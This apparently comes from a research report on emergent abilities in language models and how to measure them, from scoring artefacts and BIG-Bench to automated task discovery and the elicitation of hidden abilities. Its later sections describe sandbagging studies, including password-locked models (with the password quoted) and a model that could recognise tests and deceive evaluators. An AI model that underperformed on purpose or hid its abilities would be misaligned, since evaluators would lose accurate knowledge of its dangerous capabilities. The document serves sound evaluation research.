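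They apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA result. They estimate that on the four BIG-Bench tasks where the Brier score removed the jumps, only the largest LaMDA model did better than it would have by giving every option equal probability. If so, the smooth curve mostly shows small models becoming less confidently wrong. The estimate relies on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues adjusted the score for the number of options. Even if that guess is wrong, a continuous metric can hide a real jump as well as remove a false one.

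Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If $\eta$ is the threshold and loss follows $L(N) = L_0 + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$ for a fixed amount of training data, the ability appears at the model size

$$N^{*} = N_0\,(\eta - L_0)^{-1/\alpha}$$

This explains why an ability can seem to depend on size. But the loss figure of 2.2 does not carry over to other developers' models, because loss depends on the training text and how the developer splits it into tokens. The study also used no continuous metric on the two mathematics tests, where the model writes out its working but an answer counts only if the final result is right. Some of the flat stretch on those tests may therefore come from the scoring.

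### Evidence from 2025

Wu and Lo (2025) found a similarly mixed result with many more models in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They tested 56 models with a version of the Brier score that uses only the right option's share of the probability. Under this metric, performance on a BIG-Bench test of questions in Persian improved smoothly, but performance on MMLU and BIG-Bench arithmetic still rose sharply past a certain amount of training compute.

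The arithmetic result may be consistent with the smooth GPT-3 curves because the two metrics measure different things. Token edit distance gives credit for each correct digit, while Wu and Lo's metric gives credit for preferring the right answer to the wrong options. A model's answers could get closer to correct even if the model still can't tell the exact answer from a close wrong one.

Wu and Lo also checked whether the flat part of the curve hid changes in performance. They sorted questions into ten groups by how well the models below the threshold did on them. On the easiest questions, performance rose with scale, fell, and rose again. On the hardest, it fell at first and then recovered. These opposite changes roughly cancelled out, which kept the average flat.

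One hard question asks where heat does not flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models gave the right option an average probability of only 18 per cent, and gave 29 per cent to one that would be correct without the word "not". Learning more physics may have lowered their scores until they could also handle the negation. But part of this pattern could come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions, which was by whether models got them right. If models merely become more confident as they grow, their scores will rise on questions they happen to get right and fall on those they get wrong.

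Experiments on small models also suggest that continuous metrics do not remove every jump. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) tested whether models could pick up an earlier sequence where it had left off. Larger models learned this from fewer training examples, but models of all sizes learned it at a loss of roughly 0.065, except the smallest model in one setting. The ability to continue the sequence further began at a loss a little above 0.1. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), copies of a small addition model that differed only in their random starting point still fell into two clusters when researchers scored them by their loss on the worst token.

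*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, such as word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. This suggests that the model really reorganised, but it is weaker evidence about abilities because these measures don't test whether the model can do a task. All three studies used models far smaller than those in Wei and colleagues' catalogue.

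### Counting very rare successes

Another way to test for hidden progress is to keep the strict metric but measure it much more finely, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) did in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. An ordinary test gives a model one or a few attempts at each question, so a success rate of one in 20,000 looks like zero. Their method, PassUntil, has the model answer the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of words, until $r$ answers have passed. If that takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. They set $r$ to 1 or 2 and gave up after about 100,000 attempts.

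When $r$ is this small and successes are rare, the estimates are too high on average. At a true rate of one in a thousand and $r = 1$, the average of $1/K$ is about seven in a thousand. This bias doesn't change the order of the models, but it makes the small models look better than they are.

Hu and colleagues expected the success rate to follow $e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$, which has the same form as Schaeffer and colleagues' $p^k$. Taking the logarithm, reversing the sign and taking the logarithm again gives a straight line against $\log N$. Answer length only moves this line up or down, so a bend means that something else is affecting the score.

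They trained two series of models, one on code alone and one on code and ordinary text. They then used the models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rate of the model with 2.4 billion. The tasks were writing short programs (HumanEval), working out dates, and naming a film from a row of emojis. In the table, the simple prediction fits one line to each test as a whole, while the detailed one fits each question separately and also uses the model's loss on the right answers.

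| Task and training data | Actual success rate | Simple prediction | Detailed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, code only | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Programs, code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Dates, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Films from emojis, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline error of 0.05 per cent is the best of these, and the detailed prediction for the emoji task was 19 per cent too high. The predicted model was only 1.6 times as large as the largest model used in the fit. Still, researchers often cite the emoji task as an emergent ability, and here performance improved steadily at success rates that a normal test would have recorded as zero. This supports the claim that small models make hidden progress, but it doesn't show that the later jump is smooth, since even the largest model correctly named fewer than 3 films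 in 1,000.

Hu and colleagues also used eight BIG-Bench tasks that test whether a model can follow an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, improvement accelerated as the models grew, so a straight line through the small models' results would have underestimated the larger models. On the other three, one or both of the smallest models never succeeded within the limit, which left too few points to judge the trend.

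They prove that a chain of steps cannot cause this acceleration if each step follows the simple law. The easy steps improve first, and then the hardest step limits the whole chain, so progress slows. They suggest instead that a network may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as models grow. A curve with two mechanisms fit the scores better, but it has more adjustable numbers, and they call their test of the idea superficial.

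PassUntil works only on tasks where a guess almost never succeeds. That excludes multiple-choice tests, because a model can get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. PassUntil therefore can't be used to tell whether models make hidden progress on MMLU or C-Eval, where Du and colleagues have their best evidence of a threshold.

### Is it all in-context learning?

Lu and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation of emergent abilities that doesn't depend on the metric. They attribute them to a combination of in-context learning (using the examples in a prompt to work out what to do), memory and knowledge of language. In Krakauer and colleagues' summary of the argument, models get predictably better at using examples as they get larger, and instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions) makes larger models better at following prompts that contain no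 examples. One general skill applied to dozens of tests would then look like dozens of new abilities.

The direct way to test this is to give questions without examples to models that have had no instruction tuning, which removes both kinds of help. If a jump disappears, the larger model's advantage lay in using the prompt. If it remains, the model must have either already had the ability or memorized the answers, and the two are hard to tell apart, as with GPT-3's sums.

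The explanation is plausible for tasks that a model could already do but did not recognise from the prompt. It is less convincing for arithmetic. Solved sums in a prompt can show that the task is addition, but they don't contain the answers to new sums, and the largest GPT-3 got most two-digit additions right with no examples. Du and colleagues' results also show that examples in the prompt do not by themselves produce a flat stretch. All four tests with a threshold used examples, but so did four of the eight tests that improved steadily.

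Even where Lu and colleagues are right, forecasters still have to predict in-context learning itself. The five BIG-Bench tasks with accelerating progress tested this skill, and small models gained in-context recall at particular losses. The explanation could help forecasters, because tracking one skill would be easier than tracking hundreds of tests. But a dangerous ability that depends on examples is just as dangerous, since anyone who wants to misuse the model can supply them.

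### What this means for a forecaster

The scoring argument is strongest for multi-token answers that small models occasionally get exactly right, such as GPT-3's sums and Hu and colleagues' programs. It fails for MMLU and C-Eval, where even the probability of the right option stays at chance. It only partly explains the accelerating BIG-Bench tasks, whose success rates grow smoothly but faster than $p^k$ allows. The question remains open for GSM8K, because nobody in this debate measured it with both a continuous metric and repeated sampling.

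These cases call for different forecasting methods. When the scoring hides progress, a developer can look for it in small models by giving partial credit or sampling thousands of answers, then extend the trend to larger models. This takes more computation than an ordinary test, but it can give a warning before the usual score rises.

If an ability appears only below a loss threshold, small models' scores give no such warning. A developer who knows the threshold can use the scaling law to predict which model will cross it, but a small error in the threshold can change the prediction a lot. If the irreducible loss were 1.7 and the exponent $\alpha$ were 0.3, lowering the threshold from 2.2 to 2.1 would roughly double the model size required. So far, researchers have found thresholds only by training a model that crossed them. When every model scores at chance, developers can't tell from the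 scores whether the next model will acquire the ability or none ever will.

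## How do testers look for abilities nobody anticipated?

Partial credit and repeated sampling can uncover hidden progress on a task, but someone has to pick the task first. To find abilities that nobody anticipated, testers mostly rely on batteries, which are large, varied sets of tests. They give a battery to a trained model, hoping that some results will surprise them. A battery can include many tests that they expect the model to fail, since they are looking for the ones it unexpectedly passes.

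### BIG-Bench

The main early attempt to find unanticipated abilities was BIG-Bench, which appeared in 2022. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), BIG-Bench's organisers thought existing benchmarks were too narrow to reveal new and unexpected abilities as models grew, so they let anyone submit a task. Reviewers judged each submission on ten criteria, and contributors had to explain why the ability was worth measuring.

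*Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of the contributors, reports that 450 authors at 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks. The contributors aimed for problems they believed were beyond current models. In one such task described in the thesis, the model gets a key to a set of emojis and two rows of six emojis, and has to pick the one sentence out of five that fits both rows. Every model scored around 20 per cent, which is chance. Human raters averaged 36 per cent, and the best of them got everything right.

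The organisers tested models with millions to hundreds of billions of parameters, including OpenAI's GPT models and several of Google's. Larger models scored higher but still did poorly compared with human raters. Scores improved gradually and predictably on tasks that depended mostly on knowledge or memory, but tended to jump at a particular model size on tasks with several steps or all-or-nothing scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues later attributed many of these jumps to the scoring method.

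### Telling gradual tasks from abrupt ones

The organisers used two formulas to sort the tasks, which *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* sets out. Let $d_i$ be the change in score from one model to the next larger one, and let $I$ be the gap between the best and worst scores, with a minus sign if the best score belongs to the smaller model. Then

$$L = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}(d_i^2)}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad B = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}(d_i^2)}}$$

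where $L$ measures "linearity" and $B$, the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used in their survey, measures "breakthroughness". Suppose there are eight models. If each scores 10 points more than the one before, both measures equal 7. If the first seven score 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 6, and the eighth scores 76, $L$ falls to about 2.9 while $B$ rises to 76. One huge step raises the mean of the squared changes but leaves the median alone.

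These labels can depend on luck, because developers usually train only one model of each size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained 250 copies of a small model at each size to count from one number to another, changing only the random seed. As size increased, performance rose smoothly for some seeds and jumped sharply for others. On a similar addition task, the share of copies that learned to add numbers longer than those in training mostly grew gradually with size, but a tester with one model per size would have seen only success or failure. The researchers also reset the top layers of 80 copies of a half-billion-parameter language model and retrained them on mixtures of news text and exam questions. With one mixture, only some copies learned to answer multiple-choice questions.

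Testing more often during training makes the jumps look less abrupt. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) tested Meta's OPT models throughout training on 12 gradual and 6 abrupt BIG-Bench tasks. Average performance on the abrupt tasks began to climb steeply at a loss of about 2.1, but the climb took many checkpoints. But scores on single tasks fluctuated a lot, so a forecaster watching one task would still have had trouble predicting its later scores.

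Ye, Fu and colleagues found in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) that BIG-Bench scores are also fairly predictable from one another. They collected 56,143 results from 51 models in six families and trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of solved examples in the prompt. The network explained over 95 per cent of the variation in a randomly chosen set of results held back from training. It did almost as well on the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent as on the others.

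That was an easy test, because the network had often seen the same model attempt the same task with a different number of examples. When it had no results on a task from any model in a family, the figure fell to 86 per cent. One of the most predictable tasks was an arithmetic task with a well-known jump in performance, and Ye and colleagues suspect that the network had learned about the jump from other models' results. They expect that predicting a jump from a description of the task alone would still be hard. A tester who has just written a new task would have to predict it that way.

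### What happened once models passed the tests

Models soon passed most of BIG-Bench. In 2022 Suzgun and colleagues picked out a harder subset of 23 tasks, BIG-Bench Hard. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists their criteria, which excluded every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater, as well as tasks with fewer than 103 examples or more than three subtasks.

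By early 2025 the best models scored over 90 per cent on those too, and developers had stopped including them in their reports. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) point out in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that the subset had been easier than it looked. Eight of its 23 tasks had only two possible answers, and some had shortcuts. In a task about naming shapes from drawing commands, for example, the answer was "triangle" whenever there were three commands to draw a line.

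They replaced each task with a harder one that required similar reasoning, and kept raising the difficulty until two reference models both scored below 70 per cent. On the finished set, the best general-purpose model averaged 9.8 per cent and the best reasoning model 44.8 per cent. These are harmonic means, which a few very low scores pull down sharply. In September 2026, *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* still used the set to check whether specialist models could reason outside their own field.

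This keeps the tests useful for comparing models but changes their purpose. BIG-Bench invited any task that might show something new, whereas its successors measure a fixed range of reasoning skills at rising difficulty. Making a test harder also doesn't guarantee that it will stay useful for long. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in FrontierMath, a 2024 benchmark, to remain difficult for models for several years. OpenAI's o3 solved a quarter of them within months.

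Reading a model's answers may also reveal abilities that testers didn't anticipate. While making BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Kazemi and colleagues tried to make a task from the old set harder. The task was to work out whether expressions such as "(not True) or False" are true, so they wrote much longer expressions. The reference model did just as well. When they read its answers, they found that it was treating each expression as a line of Python code and evaluating it directly, which they could not have learned from the score.

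### Reading how models solve easy problems

Once every model gets a question right, the score no longer distinguishes them, but the steps they took to reach the answer may. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, an October 2026 study from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and several other institutions, tested whether those steps can be used to estimate how good a model is. It cites research by Akhtar and colleagues that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

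The researchers simulated saturation using existing models and benchmarks. The 16 target models came from late 2025 and early 2026, and the reference models for each target came from the preceding half-year. A problem counted as saturated if the three best reference models all solved it. The researchers collected the targets' transcripts (the full record of reasoning, messages and tool use) for these problems and kept only those with correct answers, so that differences in correctness could not provide any clues.

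They then used the harder problems to measure how able each target really was. For this they used item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each problem together. In its simplest form, a model of ability $\theta$ solves a problem of difficulty $b$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

so a model has an even chance on a problem whose difficulty equals its ability.

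Four methods tried to predict $\theta$ from the easy transcripts. Two used no judge. One of these relied on simple features such as length and prose style, and the other on an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The other two used a language model as judge, either to give each transcript a score or to compare two transcripts with each other. The baseline gave every target the average ability of the reference models. The table shows the mean squared error in $\theta$:

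| Method | All | Science | Maths | Coding | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.37 | 0.65 | 1.32 | 2.14 | 1.39 |
| Embeddings | 1.01 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.69 | 1.29 |
| Scoring one transcript | 1.01 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| Text features | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.57 |
| Comparing two transcripts | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

Comparing pairs cut the error by a factor of about five, to roughly half a unit of $\theta$ for a typical model. The improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cyber, where models work through many steps with tools. Hiding the reasoning made the predictions much worse in both areas, while hiding the tool use did so only in cyber. In coding, the method beat the baseline on all six closed models the researchers tried, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even with their reasoning hidden.

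The baseline is easy to beat, though, because it assumes no progress from one half-year to the next. A forecaster who continued the recent trend would probably beat it too. The researchers found a more serious problem when they repeated the exercise on older models. In early 2025, when the first reasoning models entered the comparison, the error in maths was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for the three others. The judge placed the reasoning models two to three units too low. Hiding their reasoning from the judge roughly halved the error, but the error was still far higher than for the other models.

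The method failed when a new kind of model arrived, which is when developers have the most reason to expect unfamiliar abilities. It also gives only one number for a whole field, without identifying which ability produced it. Testers could still use a surprisingly high number to decide where to look.

### Letting a model write the tests

People write tests slowly, and models now outgrow them quickly. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had a language model write them instead. In their system, ACD, one model acts as the "scientist" and examines another, the "subject", which may be a copy of itself. The system repeats these steps thousands of times:

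1. The scientist looks at a random sample from an archive of earlier tasks. At the start, the archive holds only trivial ones, such as repeating a greeting.
2. It proposes a new task family and writes it as a Python program with several variants of the task, instructions for the subject and a rule for scoring. It checks its own code for errors, sees how easily the subject copes, and adjusts the difficulty.
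3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and throws it away unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times, writing out its reasoning. The program checks answers that have one correct solution, and GPT-4o judges the rest. The system records a task as a discovered ability if the subject solves it consistently, and as a failure if it consistently fails.

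Afterwards, clustering software groups similar tasks, and the scientist writes a report on each group.

GPT-4o, acting as both scientist and subject, produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups over 5,000 rounds, at about ten cents a task. The tasks ranged from Sudoku and debugging to legal interpretation. With Meta's Llama 3 8B as the subject, GPT-4o produced 1,395 tasks. The researchers describe the results as thousands of discovered capabilities, but the count includes tasks that the subject failed. The filter also checks only that a task differs from others in the archive, so a task can count as new even if people have known for years that models can do it.

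One success was a new 17-clue version of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle about who lives in which house. The researchers could not find this version online, and they describe GPT-4o's solution as unexpectedly strong reasoning. One of the failures was on a much simpler task, in which GPT-4o had to reverse the order of the words in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat". It reversed and capitalised the words but did not replace "dog".

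To check the system, the researchers asked people recruited online to rate a sample of GPT-4o's tasks. The raters considered 92.2 per cent of them clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed with the raters' verdicts on the answers with an F1 of 0.86, a measure that combines the share of passed answers that were right with the share of right answers that were passed. A judge that passed every answer would also get about 0.86 if three quarters of the answers were right, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. The automatic scoring leaned towards passing wrong answers, and agreement was lowest on the tasks that the raters found very difficult. Correct verdicts matter most on those tasks, but recruits without special training are also least able to give them there.

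Lu and colleagues present one of GPT-4o's answers as surprisingly good spatial reasoning, but two of its measurements conflict. GPT-4o had to describe a solid from its front, side and top views, and called it a square pyramid. It gave the height from base to apex as 3 units and the total height as 5, which cannot both be true of a plain pyramid. Lu and colleagues do recommend using their system alongside existing tests, with people reviewing the highlights.

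A successor, *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), also has a scientist model write task families and add the successful ones to an archive. It instructs the scientist model to write tasks that might reveal "surprising capabilities or failures" and that distinguish models with different levels of expertise.

### Screening for dangerous abilities

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know about some abilities more urgently than others. These usually include cybercrime, deception, the model copying itself to other computers without help, working on a task over long periods, and situational awareness, which means knowing facts about its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. Grey and Segerie review how evaluators test for these abilities.

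For each hazard, evaluators set tasks that require the ability and try to get the model's best performance. They may supply tools, add software that helps the model plan and act, fine-tune it, or take the best of several attempts. Developers then use the results to decide which safeguards the model needs under their safety frameworks. Evaluators also test what a model tends to do when nobody is trying to draw out a particular behavior, since a model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to.

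A failed test is inconclusive even for a hazard on the list, and adding items can't easily make the list complete. Grey and Segerie argue that the danger often comes from combinations of abilities. A model that can both recognise a test and deceive might hide its other abilities from evaluators, although neither ability looks alarming alone. A list of 20 abilities contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each combination would need its own tasks.

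Claude Mythos Preview could combine several skills to join software flaws into a complete attack. A screen that tested each step separately could have measured all of those skills without showing that the model could combine them.

### Can a battery contain what nobody thought of?

A person or a model writes every test in a battery, so a battery seems unable to reveal an ability that neither had imagined. This is nearly true of BIG-Bench. Contributors had to say why an ability mattered, so somebody had thought of each ability before any model attempted the task. People were instead surprised by which models passed, as with GPT-3's arithmetic.

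In ACD, the scientist model proposes tasks instead of the contributors, and the results suggest that the model's range of ideas limits what testers can find. About a fifth of GPT-4o's proposals still counted as new after 5,000 rounds, but repeated runs ended with similar collections of tasks. The researchers take this similarity as a sign that the method gives a stable profile of a model. It also means that running GPT-4o again is unlikely to find what the first run missed.

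Changing the scientist helped more. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 examined the same GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups. These covered much of the same ground as GPT-4o's tasks and included stranger ones, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientists. Models trained on similar text may still share some blind spots, however. *SkillsBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, accepts only instructions written by people, on the grounds that a model's questions can inherit the biases of the systems under test. Its 142 contributors submitted 400 candidate tasks.

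Adding more tests does not always widen coverage. Ye and colleagues found a subset of BIG-Bench that was a third the size of BIG-Bench Hard and just as informative about how new model families would do on the remaining tasks. Much of a large battery therefore measures the same few things. A developer can save computation by running only that subset, but this relies on the new model following the patterns of older ones, and a model with an unforeseen ability might not.

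Testers can sometimes find an unforeseen ability if it also helps with ordinary tasks, because they only need to ask a question that the ability makes easier. BIG-Bench Extra Hard wasn't designed to test whether a model would turn logic puzzles into code, but researchers noticed this when they looked into a suspiciously good score. This approach works only if the ability affects at least one score and someone reads the answers.

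A battery of tests like this would have missed the Unreal Engine phrase. After a model is released, its users try far more things than any tester does, and with less idea of what should work. That is how they found the phrase, and how they found that chatbots miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". A developer who relies on users to find a model's abilities learns about them only after release.

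## Does a failed test show that an ability is absent?

Testers can also be wrong about abilities that a battery does cover. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, because the prompt, tools or budget did not bring the ability out, or because it did not try. The score can look the same in all of these cases, so a failed test alone does not show that the ability has not emerged.

### Why absence is harder to show

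*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the abilities a model exhibits from those it possesses. A model exhibits an ability if it answers well on a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if it would answer well with some reasonable prompt, one that doesn't itself supply the ability. For example, it is reasonable to ask a model to translate French words as a professional would, but not to give it a French–English dictionary.

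One success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but to set an upper bound, a tester would have to show that the model fails with every other reasonable prompt. Even for a single prompt, the evidence is limited, because a model that succeeds 3 per cent of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of failing 100 attempts in a row.

A poor prompt can make an ability seem to emerge at a larger scale than it did. For instance, a tester who gave the GPT-3 models no solved examples would have concluded that only the largest could do two-digit addition.

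If a model doesn't use its full ability on a test, its score may be a poor measure of that ability, whatever the model's size. Evaluators call strategic underperformance on a test "sandbagging". *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging that a developer builds in from sandbagging that arises from what the model has learned. Models can also underperform for other reasons. Many refuse harmful requests, and Greenblatt and colleagues cite a study in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

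A claim that a model lacks an ability assumes that testers tried hard enough to elicit it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that developers should have to state and defend this assumption. They think it may be defensible for misuse risks, because developers can give testers more access than the public will get, such as permission to fine-tune the model and a version without safety training. To assess what a model might do on its own, testers need to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify a claim that testers have done so.

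### Prompts, tools and budgets

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show what it can do. In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that on some tasks involving many steps and tools, changing the elicitation affected results much more than changing the model version. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites this finding and argues that a claim about a model's abilities is really a claim about one test configuration if it doesn't include details of the elicitation.

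A model can also fail a test because it runs out of compute before it finishes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) studies how scores change with inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. It warns that tests with low compute budgets may miss abilities that appear only at larger budgets, and that they may miss more as models advance. If so, testing small and large models at the same low budget would underestimate the large ones most.

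*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested how spending limits affect AI agents' success on security tasks. It used complete records of the agents' runs to calculate what each would have scored with a lower limit, so luck between runs didn't affect the comparison. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, success rose with spending, but the gains varied widely between models. DeepSeek v4 Pro gained almost nothing, but its original run had a low limit, so the result doesn't rule out gains from spending more.

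Spending more did not always raise scores. On BOTS v1, where agents investigate attacks by searching security logs, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score but cost less than some lower-scoring runs. Agents often spent the extra money on further searches after they had already missed the evidence they needed.

Giving newer models more inference compute also makes it harder to compare them with older ones. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, noted in a 2025 call for research proposals that OpenAI's o3 used far more inference compute on FrontierMath than earlier models had. o3's higher score therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model itself.

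Outside testers often lack the time and access to elicit much of what a model can do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers who can use only the public version of a model may run into safeguards that hide its abilities, or request limits that leave them with too few results for statistical significance. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving testers a version that doesn't refuse and letting them read the model's reasoning, which can help them tell a refusal from an inability.

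### Models with a known hidden skill

When a model fails an ordinary test, nobody knows how much ability the tester missed. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models with hidden abilities that they could measure. They trained a strong model with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and to copy a weaker model's answers otherwise. The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!"

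The model's score with the password showed what it could do. The researchers then fine-tuned the model without the password, on problems paired with good solutions, to see how much of that ability they could recover.

| Task | Problems in the data | Demonstrations needed to recover most of the ability | Best score, compared with the score using the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Often one | Close |
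| Mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | Often one | Close |
| Explaining errors in programs | 3,726 | Few, but recovery was incomplete | Well below |
| MMLU exam questions | 15,439 | A few hundred | Close |

Demonstrations from one area often restored abilities in others. Training on one category of mathematics problem restored the ability to solve the rest, and the results were similar when each category had its own password.

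Recovery on program errors seems to have been incomplete because of the demonstrations. The researchers had used reinforcement learning to make the strong model better at this task than training on the reference explanations could. When they used the strong model's own explanations as demonstrations, they recovered nearly all of its ability. A real tester wouldn't have those explanations, because the model would be hiding them.

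Poor demonstrations caused a similar problem. Locked models trained on solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often much worse than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of an Anthropic evaluation of Claude 3 that used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise if a model's hidden abilities exceeded those of the people writing the demonstrations.

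Testers who can't produce good solutions may still be able to recognise them. In one method, researchers had the model produce 640 answers, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the ability on both programming tasks, but only if the model's visible answers were good enough to start with. Recovery was worse in mathematics, because the locked model was copying a 1-billion-parameter model that hardly ever succeeded, so there were few good answers to reward. When the locked model produced random tokens instead, there were no good answers to reward.

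A lock created by fine-tuning may also be unusually easy to remove with more fine-tuning. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models, with 18 million parameters, on a fifth task, applying a series of simple functions to numbers. Models trained from the start to hide the skill took two to four times as much data to unlock as models trained to hide it later. The amounts were still small, but a toy task can't show how much data a large model would need.

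In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared several elicitation methods on models with hidden abilities. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), they found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover the abilities but activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs, could not. They recommended fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting* disputes the finding on steering because its own version of steering matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models. In the study of attention heads (parts of the network that move information between tokens), switching some of them off also recovered hidden ability with little effect on normal performance. If one elicitation method fails, that is therefore weak evidence that others will fail.

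### What one correct answer can do

In the experiments so far, the researchers already knew which models were hiding abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave testers five models. Two of them, both built from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, but the testers were not told which ones.

Prompting was unreliable on these models, but fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration recovered all the hidden ability. For each test, the testers chose one transcript in which a Claude model had solved a problem, trained the model on it repeatedly, and kept the version with the highest score. One of the sandbagging models, Cedar, then did better on every test than it had with its password. The other, Oak, was hiding ability only on a set of hacking exercises, and the testers ran out of time to try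 the method on them. A later check showed that it would have worked.

Models that weren't sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) also improved. One gained 10 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. A smaller reference model gained 10 points on some BIG-Bench Hard tasks, and it gained as much when the single demonstration came from a programming test. A 10-point gain therefore doesn't show that a model was sandbagging.

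The size of a gain does not show how much ability was hidden. Oak gained about 35 points from one demonstration but 13 from its password. The demonstration may have shown it a better way to use its tools, or taught it something about the exercises. Choosing the highest of several scores can also inflate a gain by chance, though chance is unlikely to explain a 22-point difference.

The effect of a demonstration depended on which task it came from. Training Cedar on a science question improved its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking score. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests didn't help either, although it had worked in earlier studies, including Hofstätter and colleagues'. Those studies often used training data closer to the test.

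### Did training reveal the ability or teach it?

When fine-tuning raises a model's score, the model may have had the ability all along or may have just learned it. The score can start at the same level and rise by the same amount in either case. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to distinguish the two cases by measuring how much information the model had to take in during fine-tuning.

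The tester records the model's loss on each new training example just before training on it. After $n$ examples, the excess description length is

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the trained model's average loss on new examples. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. It measures how much worse the model did while learning than it would have done if it had been fully trained from the start.

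Suppose a model guesses at random on four-option questions, for a loss of 2 bits each, and training on 1,000 questions lowers this to 0.2 bits. If the first example produces the whole improvement, the excess over that final loss, summed across the training questions, is 1.8 bits. If the loss falls steadily over all 1,000, the excess is about 900 bits. The final scores are the same, but the quick improvement suggests that training elicited an ability the model already had, while the slow one suggests that training taught it.

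Random answers provide a check. A model can memorise them, but its loss on new questions stays at 2 bits, so the expected excess is zero. Donoway and colleagues also warn that a model may first learn the required answer format, which lowers the loss quickly without improving the ability being tested. They recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself.

Measuring the information in demonstrations also helps to explain why MMLU needed hundreds of them. The answer in each MMLU demonstration is a single letter, which gives a model much less to learn from than a complete program does. The number of demonstrations is therefore a poor guide to how well hidden an ability was.

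*Bits That Count* applied the measure to several model families and to tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to reach much of its best performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more bits. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

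Another way to limit how much a model can learn is to let training change only a few of its parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that changing just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between an untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text, so most of the ability must have been there already. Closing 95 per cent of the gap required changing thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, so training could have taught the model more in that case.

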